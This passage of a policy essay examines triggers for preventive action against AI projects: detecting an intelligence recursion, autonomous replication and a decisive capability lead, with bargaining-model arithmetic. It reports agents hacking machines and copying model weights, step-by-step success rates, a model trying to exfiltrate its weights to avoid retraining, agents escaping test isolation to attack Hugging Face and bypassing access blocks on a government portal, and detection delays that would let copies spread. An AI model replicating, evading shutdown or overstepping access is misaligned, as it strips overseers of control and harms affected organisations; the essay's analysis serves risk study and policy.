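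They also rank research abilities in four levels: engineering, running experiments, having ideas, and finally strategy and leadership. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two. Full automation needs all four, so the clearest evidence may appear only shortly before it happens. As a partial remedy, they suggest measuring how quickly AI advances through the lower levels.

Some evidence about the higher rungs has appeared since. Anthropic compared the next steps that its models proposed in research sessions with the ones people chose. Its best model made the better choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. An increase of that size in five months is the kind of early sign that CSET's participants were looking for, though choosing a good next step isn't the same as choosing a good research programme.

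Hendrycks, by contrast, maintains that a recursion would be "discernible". The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because CSET's conclusion is about forecasting an acceleration, whereas Hendrycks is describing a process that has already begun. Such a process could be obvious even if it had been impossible to predict. Recursion could then be used as a trigger, but it would be a lagging indicator, so its usefulness would depend on how soon after the start somebody noticed it.

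The features of a recursion that sound most conspicuous, such as the number of AI agents and the computing they use, may not distinguish it from ordinary work. *Superintelligence Strategy* illustrates a recursion with 10,000 copies of an AI researcher. Anthropic already had about 30,000 agents at work on one platform in August 2026, and it reported that none of the research it measured was fully autonomous. Each of those agents was presumably far less capable than the researcher in the illustration, but a spy would not learn that by counting them or measuring their computing use.

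The difference lies in who directs the work, and the records contain very little text about direction. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its research agents wrote. That fraction might stay minimal even if the agents set the whole agenda, because a decision about which experiment to run takes a few sentences, while the code for it may take thousands of lines. An evaluator who could read the decisions and talk to the staff would have a good chance of noticing that the agents had taken over the agenda, but someone tracking totals from abroad would not. Hendrycks's claim is therefore plausible for people inside the laboratory and for spies with very good access, but doubtful for everyone else.

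Reports also take time to reach even a friendly government. Anthropic released its August figures in the middle of September, and METR's assessment of October appeared on 5 November. Both came out within about a month of the period they describe, roughly the 30 days assumed earlier for detection. An earlier review took longer. METR (2026) published its assessment of the automated-research section of Anthropic's February risk report on 8 May, 69 days after the end of February. The assessment covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, although Anthropic had released Mythos Preview in April. If a government learned of a recursion after 69 days and needed another 44 to decide and act, it would be ready on day 113, about three weeks after a three-month process had finished.

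## Autonomous replication as a trigger

A government that notices a recursion in time can in principle end it by disabling the laboratory's datacentres, because the process depends on them. Autonomous replication could remove that option, because copies of an AI system running independently on unidentified computers would keep running even if its developer closed down. Sabotage, inspections and orders to stop all depend on knowing where a project is located.

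### What a system needs in order to replicate

To replicate on its own, an AI system needs a copy of its weights and computers that can run them, which for most capable models means machines with specialised chips. It has to rent those computers with money it has earned or stolen, or break into somebody else's. To stay in operation, it also has to pay any bills, avoid notice, and set up elsewhere when someone shuts a copy down.

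The difficulty of the first step depends on the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, because its developer has published them. A closed model, such as Claude or GPT, would have to steal its own weights from its developer's guarded storage.

A system must complete all of these steps to replicate, so an average score across them can be very misleading. Suppose a system always gets money and computers, obtains its weights 35% of the time, and stays in operation 5% of the time. Its average score is 60%, but if the steps are independent, its chance of completing all four is less than 2%. It could try again after a failure, but each failed theft or rejected payment might alert someone.

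The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies similar reasoning to loss of control in general. To cause loss of control, an AI system would have to combine several abilities in sequence, over long periods and in the real world, and the report judged that the systems of early 2026 could not do this.

### Tests up to 2025

METR's early tests now serve mainly as a baseline. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built four simple agents by giving language models tools, and tested them on 12 tasks related to acquiring resources, copying themselves and coping with unfamiliar problems. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, though they made some progress on harder ones. The researchers warned that these results gave little assurance about the next generation of models unless developers also tested those models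 partway through training. The researchers also expected that further training could make even the existing models considerably more competent.

A year later, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, could already replicate themselves, and could use this ability to avoid shutdown and create a chain of copies. They warned that humanity might eventually lose control.

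The title overstated the result. The Beijing signatories' red line was about AI systems copying themselves without human approval, but Pan and colleagues had told their agents to do it. Other researchers later pointed out that the agents also had direct access to the machine they were copying to, so they didn't have to find, rent or break into one. The experiment did show that fairly weak models could do the copying step.

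Pan and colleagues defended their method in a follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). They wrote that earlier evaluators had tested separate subtasks, while their own test covered replication from start to finish. Testing the whole process is an advantage, because agents that can do each subtask may still fail to combine them, but this test started after most of the obstacles to replication.

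The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, took the opposite approach with RepliBench in 2025. Its 20 families of tasks cover obtaining model weights, obtaining computing power, setting up a copy of the model and keeping it running, but a model doesn't have to do them all in one attempt. In 15 of the 20 families, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

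The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracks 11 of the 20 over time. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models did best at simplified versions of the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to set up copies and maintain access to the machines.

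The UK AI Security Institute considered real-world success unlikely at that point. When the UK government (2025) announced the findings, it too stressed that these were controlled tests. According to the Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate, or that it would try to without being told.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed this evidence for models up to mid-2025 and rated autonomous replication "speculative" because the findings of Pan and colleagues conflicted with those of RepliBench. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely replication is. The paper also notes that realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities may be impossible to run responsibly, a problem that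 better models won't solve. Nobody should release a model onto the internet to find out whether it can keep running there, so evaluators will probably always have weaker evidence about staying in operation than about the other steps.

### Breaking in and copying in 2026

The most important new result comes from Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents to break into a computer, install a model on it and start the model. They ran more than 1,000 experiments and counted an attempt as successful if the new copy answered requests.

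Qwen3.5-122B, one of Alibaba's open-weight models, copied itself in 19% of the runs in which it didn't refuse the task. The smaller and newer Qwen3.6-27B reached 33% on a single chip.

The researchers also tested closed models, which can't reach their own weights, by having them install a copy of Qwen. These results therefore measure much of the skill needed for replication, but they aren't rates of *self*-replication. For Claude, they show how the weakest step moved from one generation to the next:

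| Model | Released | Runs without refusal | Took over the target | Copied the weights | New copy worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 (81%) |

Opus 4 could already take over the target every time but usually failed to copy the weights. Opus 4.5 could usually copy them but then failed to get the copy working. Opus 4.6 had little trouble with either step in this test. Testing only the break-in would have shown almost no change over these nine months, and tracking only the final success rate would have shown a jump from 16% to 81% in about three months. The intermediate steps gave more warning, since progress on copying the weights was obvious in November.

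OpenAI's models also changed abruptly. GPT-5 succeeded in none of its 47 runs and GPT-5.1 in none of its 85, but GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of the 36 runs in which it didn't refuse the task. It refused in another 46, so its success rate over all runs was 15%. Refusal provides some protection, but the researchers found that rewording a request could get around it, and anyone with the weights of an open model can train it not to refuse.

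In another experiment, Air and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on one machine, and the model spread to three more, one after another, on different continents. Each new copy attacked the next machine without human help. The spread took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per machine, before the researchers ended it. The process was less reliable in a separate series with the larger Qwen model, where success fell from 19% on the first machine to 9% on the second and 6% on the third.

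The targets were also easy. Each had one simple weakness and no defences. The researchers had equipped it with suitable chips and told the agent where to find it. No agent had to earn money, and nobody was trying to shut the copies down. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory is probably finding suitable machines that are both reachable and vulnerable.

The result contradicts part of the Institute's 2025 assessment, since setting up a working copy is no longer a weakness of the best models, at least on easy targets. It doesn't address the other late step, keeping the copies running while someone is looking for them.

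### The ability as a trigger

"Autonomous replication" could refer to three triggers: a model shows the ability in a test, a system attempts to replicate, or a population of copies is already established. Using the ability as the trigger would give a government the earliest warning, because evaluators can look for it before a model has done anything wrong. But the ability of a model to copy itself onto an easy target is already too common to single out an intolerable project. Qwen3.6-27B runs on a chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, and anyone can download it. Sabotaging Alibaba's datacentres now would not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

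Evaluators could set a harder test, with well-defended targets, no money provided and a team hunting for the copies over several weeks. This should exclude today's small open models and would be closer to the real danger. But it would be expensive to run and still artificial, for the reason Uuk and colleagues give.

Developers have meanwhile given autonomous replication less weight. Anthropic's policy originally made it a trigger for stronger safeguards known as ASL-3. The 2024 version reduced it to a "checkpoint" that did not require those safeguards, and the 2026 version removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds, according to Air and colleagues. OpenAI moved autonomous replication from the capabilities it tracks to those it is researching, so a high score no longer delays a release.

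Both companies did this as scores were rising quickly, which looks odd. One defence is that a model's ability to copy itself does little harm if the model never tries to use it and couldn't do much damage once it had spread. But a company that doesn't measure this ability closely may not notice when those conditions change.

### An attempt as a trigger

The Beijing signatories' wording is closest to this version. An attempt is also better evidence of danger than the ability alone, because it shows that the system will use that ability. The Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts in its tests by the end of 2025.

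Researchers have provoked attempts, though. In one experiment that Air and colleagues cite, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents suggesting that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy its weights elsewhere in 35% to 80% of trials, depending on the setup, compared with 0.5% in the control condition.

Some attempts may be much more innocent. In another study they cite, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when researchers gave them access to a computer cluster and put them under operational pressure. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a newer test of this kind, in which agents work while an automated process periodically shuts down deployed services to free up resources. An agent that starts an extra copy of a service then might just be doing its job, much as an engineer adds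 servers when a website is busy. To be useful, the trigger would have to specify that the system copied itself without permission, preferably despite clear instructions not to.

The developer is best placed to see autonomous replication. METR's running list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, includes 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its task and hid something. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent in the listed incidents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring, if applied, could have caught all of these incidents.

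METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also assessed the risk of agents starting a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run without human knowledge or permission, inside the companies that made them (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI). METR judged that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not to make it highly robust. A June progress report from METR (2026) specifies that they could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

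This is reassuring about early 2026, though METR expected more robust deployments to become much more plausible within months. The reassurance also applies only to the companies' own computers, which a developer can search and turn off. Agents on rented or stolen machines elsewhere would be much harder to find.

A failed attempt at autonomous replication would give a developer a clear reason to restrict the model, and it would give a government a reason to demand an explanation. A foreign rival would usually hear about it only from spies or a public disclosure. If an attempt succeeded, the next copy might follow within an hour, so a government that needs weeks to decide and act could not stop the spread by attacking the original laboratory.

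### How large a population would matter

In November 2024, METR described a "rogue replication threat model", which treats autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct kind of threat. The number of copies that matters depends on whether the concern is the difficulty of removing them all or the harm they could do together.

Even a small population of AI copies could be very hard to remove completely. Suppose investigators have a 95% chance of finding each copy. If the searches are independent, they have a 60% chance of finding every copy in a group of 10, but only a 0.6% chance in a group of 100. Even with a 99% chance of finding each copy, they would probably miss at least one of the 100, and that copy could start replicating again. The searches might not be independent, since copies that share a bank account or software could lead investigators to each other.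 But a hundred well-separated copies would probably be enough to make eradication doubtful.

Doing harm by weight of numbers takes far more copies, and copies cost money. At the rental prices that Air and colleagues give, running them all year would cost roughly:

| Number of copies | Small Qwen model ($1–2 an hour) | Larger Qwen model ($5–8 an hour) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $0.9–1.8 million | $4.4–7.0 million |
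| 1,000 | $8.8–17.5 million | $44–70 million |
| 30,000 | $263–526 million | $1.3–2.1 billion |

The last row matches the roughly 30,000 agents that Anthropic was running on one internal platform in August 2026. These figures are crude because one machine can often serve several agents at once, and because the most capable models need more hardware than either Qwen model. Agents that stole computing power would not pay rent, but they would still need that many suitable machines.

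A hundred copies of an AI could perhaps fund themselves through a modest criminal business. They might commit a lot of fraud, but that would be a matter for the police. Tens of thousands of copies would have to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year or use a great many expensive chips, and would become harder to hide as their numbers grew. They would also face companies and governments with far more computing power. A population that is dangerous because of its size should therefore be detectable before it reaches that size, if someone is monitoring payments and chip use.

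A small number of copies is less comforting if each one is very capable. A hundred copies of today's Qwen would not justify attacking anyone, but a hundred copies of a model that could help design a pandemic virus, or break into almost any network, might. A threshold based on the number of copies would therefore have to fall as models improved, which would make it depend heavily on the other triggers.

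Growth also depends on whether each copy produces more than one successor before someone shuts it down, as with the reproduction number for recursive self-improvement. With the 6% success rate on the third machine, a copy would need about 17 suitable targets to produce one successor on average. At an hour per attempt, it could try them all within a day. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, so the main limit on growth would be the supply of vulnerable machines with the right chips, rather than time. That supply is still small but growing.

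Even after a population of copies is established, stopping the original project could prevent more capable models from escaping. But measures that target the copies' machines and money would be more useful. Cloud companies could check their customers more carefully, banks could block payments, and owners of vulnerable computers could secure them. An established population is therefore a poor trigger for preventive action against a project, because by then most of what that action was meant to prevent has happened.

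### Detection delays in 2026

Two incidents in 2026 give some idea of how quickly anyone would notice autonomous replication. In both, OpenAI's agents took unauthorised actions on other organisations' systems, but they did not replicate, which would have meant setting up copies of themselves on new computers and keeping those copies running independently.

The first was the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models in cybersecurity evaluations got past the controls isolating them from the internet and acted in ways "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Fortune (2026) dates the start of the attack to 9 July. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and the company cut off their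 access on 13 July.

Hugging Face took about two days, over a weekend, to expel the agents, and disclosed the attack on 16 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said it still did not know which model was responsible, or even whether it was closed or open. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day without realising that its own agents had carried out the attack. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered a related attack on its internal systems on 19 July. It realised the two were connected on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that they had already been revoked.

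OpenAI therefore took nine days after the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems to recognise its own part, although it was running the agents and had their records. A foreign government would have had neither advantage, and would also have needed to find out whose agents they were before it could act against the project.

Hugging Face also used AI in its defence, first to flag the intrusion and then to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. The safety filters on commercial models blocked its first attempts at this analysis because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so it used an open-weight model on its own computers. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

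The second case took much longer to come to light. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines reportedly got past repeated access blocks on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. The AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* page records that the agent read non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, though officials knew of no access to personal Medicare information. The Australian government learned of this on 10 September, 84 days later. That interval combines the time OpenAI took to discover the access with the time it took to report it. If a government needed another 44 days to decide and act, as in the earlier example, it would be ready on day 128.

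A replicating system might be harder to notice than these agents, because it would have a reason to hide. It might also be easier to notice, because it would have to move very large files and keep chips busy for weeks, although many legitimate AI businesses do the same. If detection took as long as it did in these cases, the copies would have plenty of time to spread. A single line of copies, each making one successor in an hour and then stopping, would reach 216 machines in nine days and about 2,000 in 84, if it never failed and never ran out of targets. Current models fail often and suitable targets are scarce, but nothing else in this calculation would limit the spread.

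Hugging Face expelled the agents a week before anyone knew whose they were. A computer's owner or a cloud company can cut off an intruder without identifying it. They can probably act against replication well before a government that must first establish which laboratory is responsible and then decide whether to attack it.

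## A decisive capability lead as a trigger

A decisive capability lead would be dangerous even if the AI did exactly what its owner wanted, because the owner could impose its will on everyone else. This differs from the danger of an AI system that spreads across stolen computers, which comes from nobody controlling it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014), meaning one large enough, technologically or otherwise, for its holder to take over the world. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a newer definition, under which the holder must be able to secure the outcomes it prefers in every area of power and keep that position indefinitely. Duration matters because a government might tolerate a lead that it expects to close within two years, even if it would go to war to prevent a permanent one.

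A lead is a comparison between two projects, whereas automating research, replicating and helping with weapons are things that a single project or its models can do. A model that would terrify Beijing if only the United States had it might be tolerable if China had its equal. In a comment on the essay by Wildeford and Delaney, a defender of MAIM argued that a state's security depends on the gap in capability between nations, however capable any one of them is. On this view, a threatened state can remove the threat by catching up or stealing the weights, without destroying anything. The commenter said theft is arguably a form of the sabotage that MAIM relies on, since it narrows the gap.

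A country with more computing power can still have an advantage over a rival with an equally capable model, though. In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States leads China by a few months in AI research and development but has about nine times as much computing power for AI. If China stole the best American model and both countries used all their AI computing power to run it, the United States could still run about nine copies for every Chinese one.

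The size of a lead also depends on which rival it is measured against. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* points out that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage an American project, because Russia cannot otherwise compete in AI. Even if the United States and China were satisfied with the balance between them, Russia would still be unable to match either.

In the United States, companies hold the lead, but rivals may not distinguish it from a lead held by the government. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers consistently treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, as a sign of American state power.

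### Why a state might fight over a lead that doesn't exist yet

War destroys things that both sides want, so two rational governments should prefer to agree on roughly the division that a war would produce. If one side had an 80% chance of winning, both would do better if the other handed over about 80% of what they dispute. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies James Fearon's 1995 paper "Rationalist Explanations for War", which gives two main reasons why governments fail to reach such a deal. They may disagree about who would win, because each has private information and a motive to bluff. Or they may be unable to commit to a deal. A state that is about to become much stronger can promise not to exploit its strength, but nobody can hold it to that promise once it is strong.

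A simple version of Fearon's model shows when the inability to commit leads to war. Two states divide a stake worth 1 each year. One state is rising and the other is declining, and whoever wins a war takes the whole stake for good. The model needs four quantities:

- *p*₁ is the rising side's chance of winning a war now.
- *p*₂ is its chance of winning from next year on.
- *d* is the weight a government gives to next year compared with this year, which makes the stake worth 1/(1 − *d*) in total.
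- *c* is what a war would cost the declining side.

For the declining side, war now is worth:

(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *d*) − *c*

The most that the rising side can offer in return for peace is the whole of this year's stake. From next year, it has to give the declining side only as much as that side could get by fighting, which will be less than it is now. The declining side can always give in without a fight, so this amount can't fall below zero. Peace is therefore worth at most:

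1 + *d* × max(0, (1 − *p*₂)/(1 − *d*) − *c*)

The declining side attacks if war now is worth more than peace. As long as it could still gain something by fighting next year, the comparison simplifies to:

*d* × *p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *d*)²

Suppose *d* is 0.9, which makes the stake worth 10 in total, and the two sides are evenly matched now, so *p*₁ is 0.5. If war costs the declining side 0.3, it attacks if *p*₂ is above about 0.56. An expected shift of about six percentage points is therefore enough to start a war, even if neither government has misjudged anything.

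Raising the cost of war changes little at first. At a cost of 3, the declining side still attacks once *p*₂ passes 0.59, because waiting a year would not lower the cost. At a cost of 4 or more it never attacks, because war is then worth at most 1, and that side can get as much by taking this year's stake and giving in afterwards.

The expected shift matters much more than the present balance, as these examples show for a cost of 0.3:

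| Rising side's chance of winning now | Its chance next year | Value of war now | Most that peace can offer | Declining side's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 6.7 | 5.2 | Attack |
| 50% | 55% | 4.7 | 4.8 | Peace |
| 50% | 80% | 4.7 | 2.5 | Attack |
| 80% | 80% | 1.7 | 2.5 | Peace |
| 90% | 100% | 0.7 | 1.0 | Peace |

A state that would probably win a war today attacks a rival that is only about to draw level. A much weaker state, whose rival has an 80% chance of beating it, stays at peace because it expects no change. By the time a rival's chance of victory is rising from 90% to certainty, it is too late for the declining state to attack, and in this example it never attacks once that chance has reached 87%. The declining state therefore has its strongest reason to attack before its rival gains a decisive lead, and almost no reason once the lead is complete.

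The speed of the change also matters. The declining side attacks if the rising side goes from 50% to 100% in a single year, but never attacks if the rise happens in steps of five percentage points a year, because each step is small enough for the rising side to compensate the declining side. That compensation takes 92% of the stake in the first year. A leading AI power would therefore have to share most of the benefits of its lead while still building it, which few governments would find easy to justify to their own public. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the same bargaining model to conflict between people and AI systems with their own goals. It recommends capping increases in AI capabilities because sudden shifts in power make it hard for the two sides to strike a credible bargain.

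Fearon's model is about war, while most proposals about AI involve sabotage. One way to adapt the model is to treat the expected loss from sabotage as the risk that it leads to war, multiplied by the loss from that war. Suppose a nuclear war would cause a loss of 100, ten times the stake's total value, and that sabotage would otherwise work as well as a war. If the risk of escalation is 2%, the expected loss is 2, and an evenly matched state that expects its rival to become dominant goes ahead with sabotage. At 5%, the expected loss is 5 and the state holds back, but no intelligence service can reliably tell these two risks apart.

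### RAND's framework for preventive attack

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, have examined what else might influence such a decision. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, developed a framework and applied it to three scenarios. The newsletter Import AI quotes its four main variables, which are:

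- the characteristics of the expected shift in the balance of power
- how effective the available preventive strategies are
- what those strategies cost
- how inevitable conflict with the rival seems

Only the first and third correspond directly to quantities in Fearon's model. The model assumes that a war settles the matter permanently, but sabotage may delay a project by only a few months. It also assumes that the rising side will use all its new strength. A government that doesn't expect its rival to do this has much less to fear from the same shift. This is presumably why few people in Canada or Britain discuss bombing American datacentres.

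Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. In the passage that Import AI quotes, they say it is highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if those leaders also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops AGI first. They still judge war unlikely in a revised version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

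Both versions also find that states are more likely to attack preventively to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. In MAIM, lagging states sabotage the leader instead. Fearon's model suggests why the leader might be more willing to attack. Suppose a state with a monopoly faces a rival that has a 10% chance of winning now and will have a 50% chance once it catches up. With *d* still at 0.9, the leader attacks at any cost below 8. The state in the earlier example, which was level with its rival and expected to be dominated, attacked only at costs below 4. The follower's project may therefore be in more danger than the leader's, even though a decisive lead is supposed to identify the leader's project as the intolerable one.

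If belief in powerful AI makes an attack more likely, then explaining powerful AI to governments could be dangerous. Import AI describes this as a trap for people who work on AI policy, since keeping leaders ignorant seems crazy too. Exercises provide some evidence that such beliefs change what officials want to do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series in which participants advised the US government how to respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual processes. Bypassing them would shorten the 30 days allowed for deciding in the earlier example, but fewer people would check the evidence.

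In a different game about the AI race, governments that saw themselves as falling behind sometimes used military action to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). The game's developers said this concern had grown over time. Although players don't face the consequences of a real war, the game's result fits MAIM better than Burdette and Demelash's argument.

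RAND has continued this work in 2026. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game for exploring when competitors might use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival down, and how their beliefs about AI timelines affect the risks they take. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, takes a mathematical approach and starts with a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and the option of striking first, each of which makes the rivalry less stable.

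Repetition doesn't help, which is slightly surprising because in many games it encourages cooperation, since a player who cheats today can expect punishment tomorrow. A decisive lead weakens that protection because a state that has one need not fear punishment. Patell and Guest make a similar point about broken promises, since states usually rely on repeated dealings to hold each other to account for them. Root does find that cooperation may be possible once the model includes dangers to both countries, such as misaligned AI and the spread of the technology to others.

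*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes. It proposes making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. In Fearon's model, this would reduce how much a rival's lead could change the odds of winning. On the podcast RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), Frelinger said that the instability arises because "this is all about expectations for the future", including fears that countries bring on themselves.

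### How a few months can become a large gap

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that any country will gain a large lead, because AI may never make a sudden jump. They cite 2022 to 2025, when the United States stayed ahead but progress came at a "digestible pace" and China was only about six months behind.

In reply, a defender of MAIM accepted that countries have little reason to sabotage a rival whose lead everyone expects to stay small. But if development speeds up, perhaps during an intelligence recursion, a lead of a few months could mean a much larger gap in capability than it does now.

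The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has recently been rising by about 15 points a year, so a four-month lead is worth about 5 points. If the leader then sped up tenfold, as *Superintelligence Strategy* assumes for a recursion, while its rival continued at the old pace, the leader would gain 50 points over the next four months and the rival 5. The gap would grow from 5 points to 50. For comparison, about 41 points separate GPT-4, released in March 2023, from GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026.

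This is only an illustration. Nobody knows whether a tenfold speed-up is achievable, whether the index would still be meaningful so far above today's models, or how many points would make a military difference. But the arithmetic supports the commenter's reply. If the rival then sped up in the same way, it would still be four months behind, and the gap would stay at 50 points.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive". It also quotes the view that the leader may reach a point after which it can maintain or widen its advantage indefinitely. A rival that accepted this view would have to act before that point, but might recognise the point only after it had passed.

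The gap also grows while governments deliberate. If a government acted 74 days after the acceleration began, as in the earlier example, the gap would grow from 5 points to about 32. Without the 30 days for detection, it would reach about 21.

Theft could close the gap, and Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal a model if it wanted to, given current security. But if the leader progressed at ten times the usual pace, a stolen model would be 12.5 points behind the leader's newest one after a month, a gap that would normally take nearly a year to open, so China would have to keep stealing. China could also use the stolen model to speed up its own research, but by Parrack's figures it would have only a ninth of the computing power to run it on.

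Parrack thinks the United States can slow its frontier research for safety without losing its main advantage, a multiyear lead in computing power. If he is right, slowing down would also reduce the chance of the sudden shift in power that provokes an attack in Fearon's model. A rival might still fear that the United States could later use its advantage to start a recursion.

### Released models and hidden ones

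Most public estimates of the gap between countries or companies compare publicly available models. Epoch and the UK AI Security Institute, for example, track how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. These comparisons help predict when a capability will become widely available, but a government worried about a decisive lead wants to know about unreleased models.

If each developer has a model for a while before releasing it, then:

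actual lag = published lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

Suppose the follower releases an equivalent model six months after the leader. If the leader holds its models for four months before release and the follower holds its models for one, the follower is actually nine months behind. If the leader holds its models for one month and the follower for six, the follower is only one month behind. An analyst who knew both release dates could therefore badly underestimate or overestimate the leader's actual lead.

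Mythos Preview and Astra both existed inside their companies for weeks before release. Holding a model back for a month hides little more than one point of progress on Epoch's index at the present rate, but would hide 12.5 points if progress were ten times faster.

Releasing a model also helps competitors catch up. Elbaum (2026) warns in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that adversaries don't need to break into American military systems, because they can extract what they want from the publicly released models those systems rely on. (Distillation means training one model on the output of another.) A developer can prevent this by keeping its best model private. A state that wanted a lasting lead would have good reason to do so, which would make the most worrying kind of lead the hardest for foreign analysts to learn about.

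Delaney thinks a few well-placed spies in the leading project would provide decent knowledge of its capabilities and plans, which satellites cannot provide. States can mislead observers even about conventional weapons, which are easier to count. The Soviet Union reportedly flew the same planes over a military parade more than once to make its air force look bigger.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival has already hacked its systems. Both sides might then go to war expecting to win. This would add Fearon's problem of private information to the problem of commitment.

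A government can also mistakenly believe that a rival has a decisive lead. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in long-range missiles, when the United States was ahead. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that people make a similar mistake when they claim that slowing American AI would let China win the race. Rendall and colleagues add that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. The mistaken belief in a missile gap led to an arms build-up, but it could have started a war if the United States had promised to attack any country with a decisive lead in missiles.

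Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, sees the greatest danger in a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives. In her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), she argues that a faster and more transparent race might be more stable, because states would come to share expectations. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, argues in the same volume that speed is itself a danger, since companies and countries cut corners on safety and security to keep up. Fearon's model partly supports both arguments. Transparency helps rivals agree on who would win, but speed turns a series of small shifts into a large one, and two governments that agree perfectly about a large coming shift may still fight.

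### Can anyone know that a lead is decisive?

Even a visible lead of 50 points might not be enough to overpower a nuclear-armed rival. Wildeford and Delaney expect that states could harden their nuclear forces well enough for some to survive an AI-enabled first strike. Fearon, whose model explains why an expected shift in power could cause a war, agrees in his contribution to the volume by Kreps and colleagues. He doubts that AI will produce a shift that large between nuclear powers, because he thinks AGI will provide neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect missile defence. A defender can use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb.

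A rough calculation shows how good an attacker would have to be. If the victim has 300 warheads and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying or intercepting each one, three would still get through on average, and there would be only about a 5% chance that none did. For a 95% chance that none got through, the attacker would need a success rate of 99.98% against each warhead. This assumes that the outcome for each warhead is independent of the others. A cyberattack on the system that gives the launch orders might disable all the warheads at once, so the attacker's chances could be much better, but also much harder to estimate.

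In written testimony to the US Senate, RAND's Jim Mitre described a "wonder weapon" that might emerge suddenly from AGI, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. His example was a first cyber strike that completely disables the victim's ability to strike back in cyberspace. Such a strike would give the attacker a huge advantage, but the victim would still have its nuclear weapons, so the advantage might not be decisive by Bostrom's standard.

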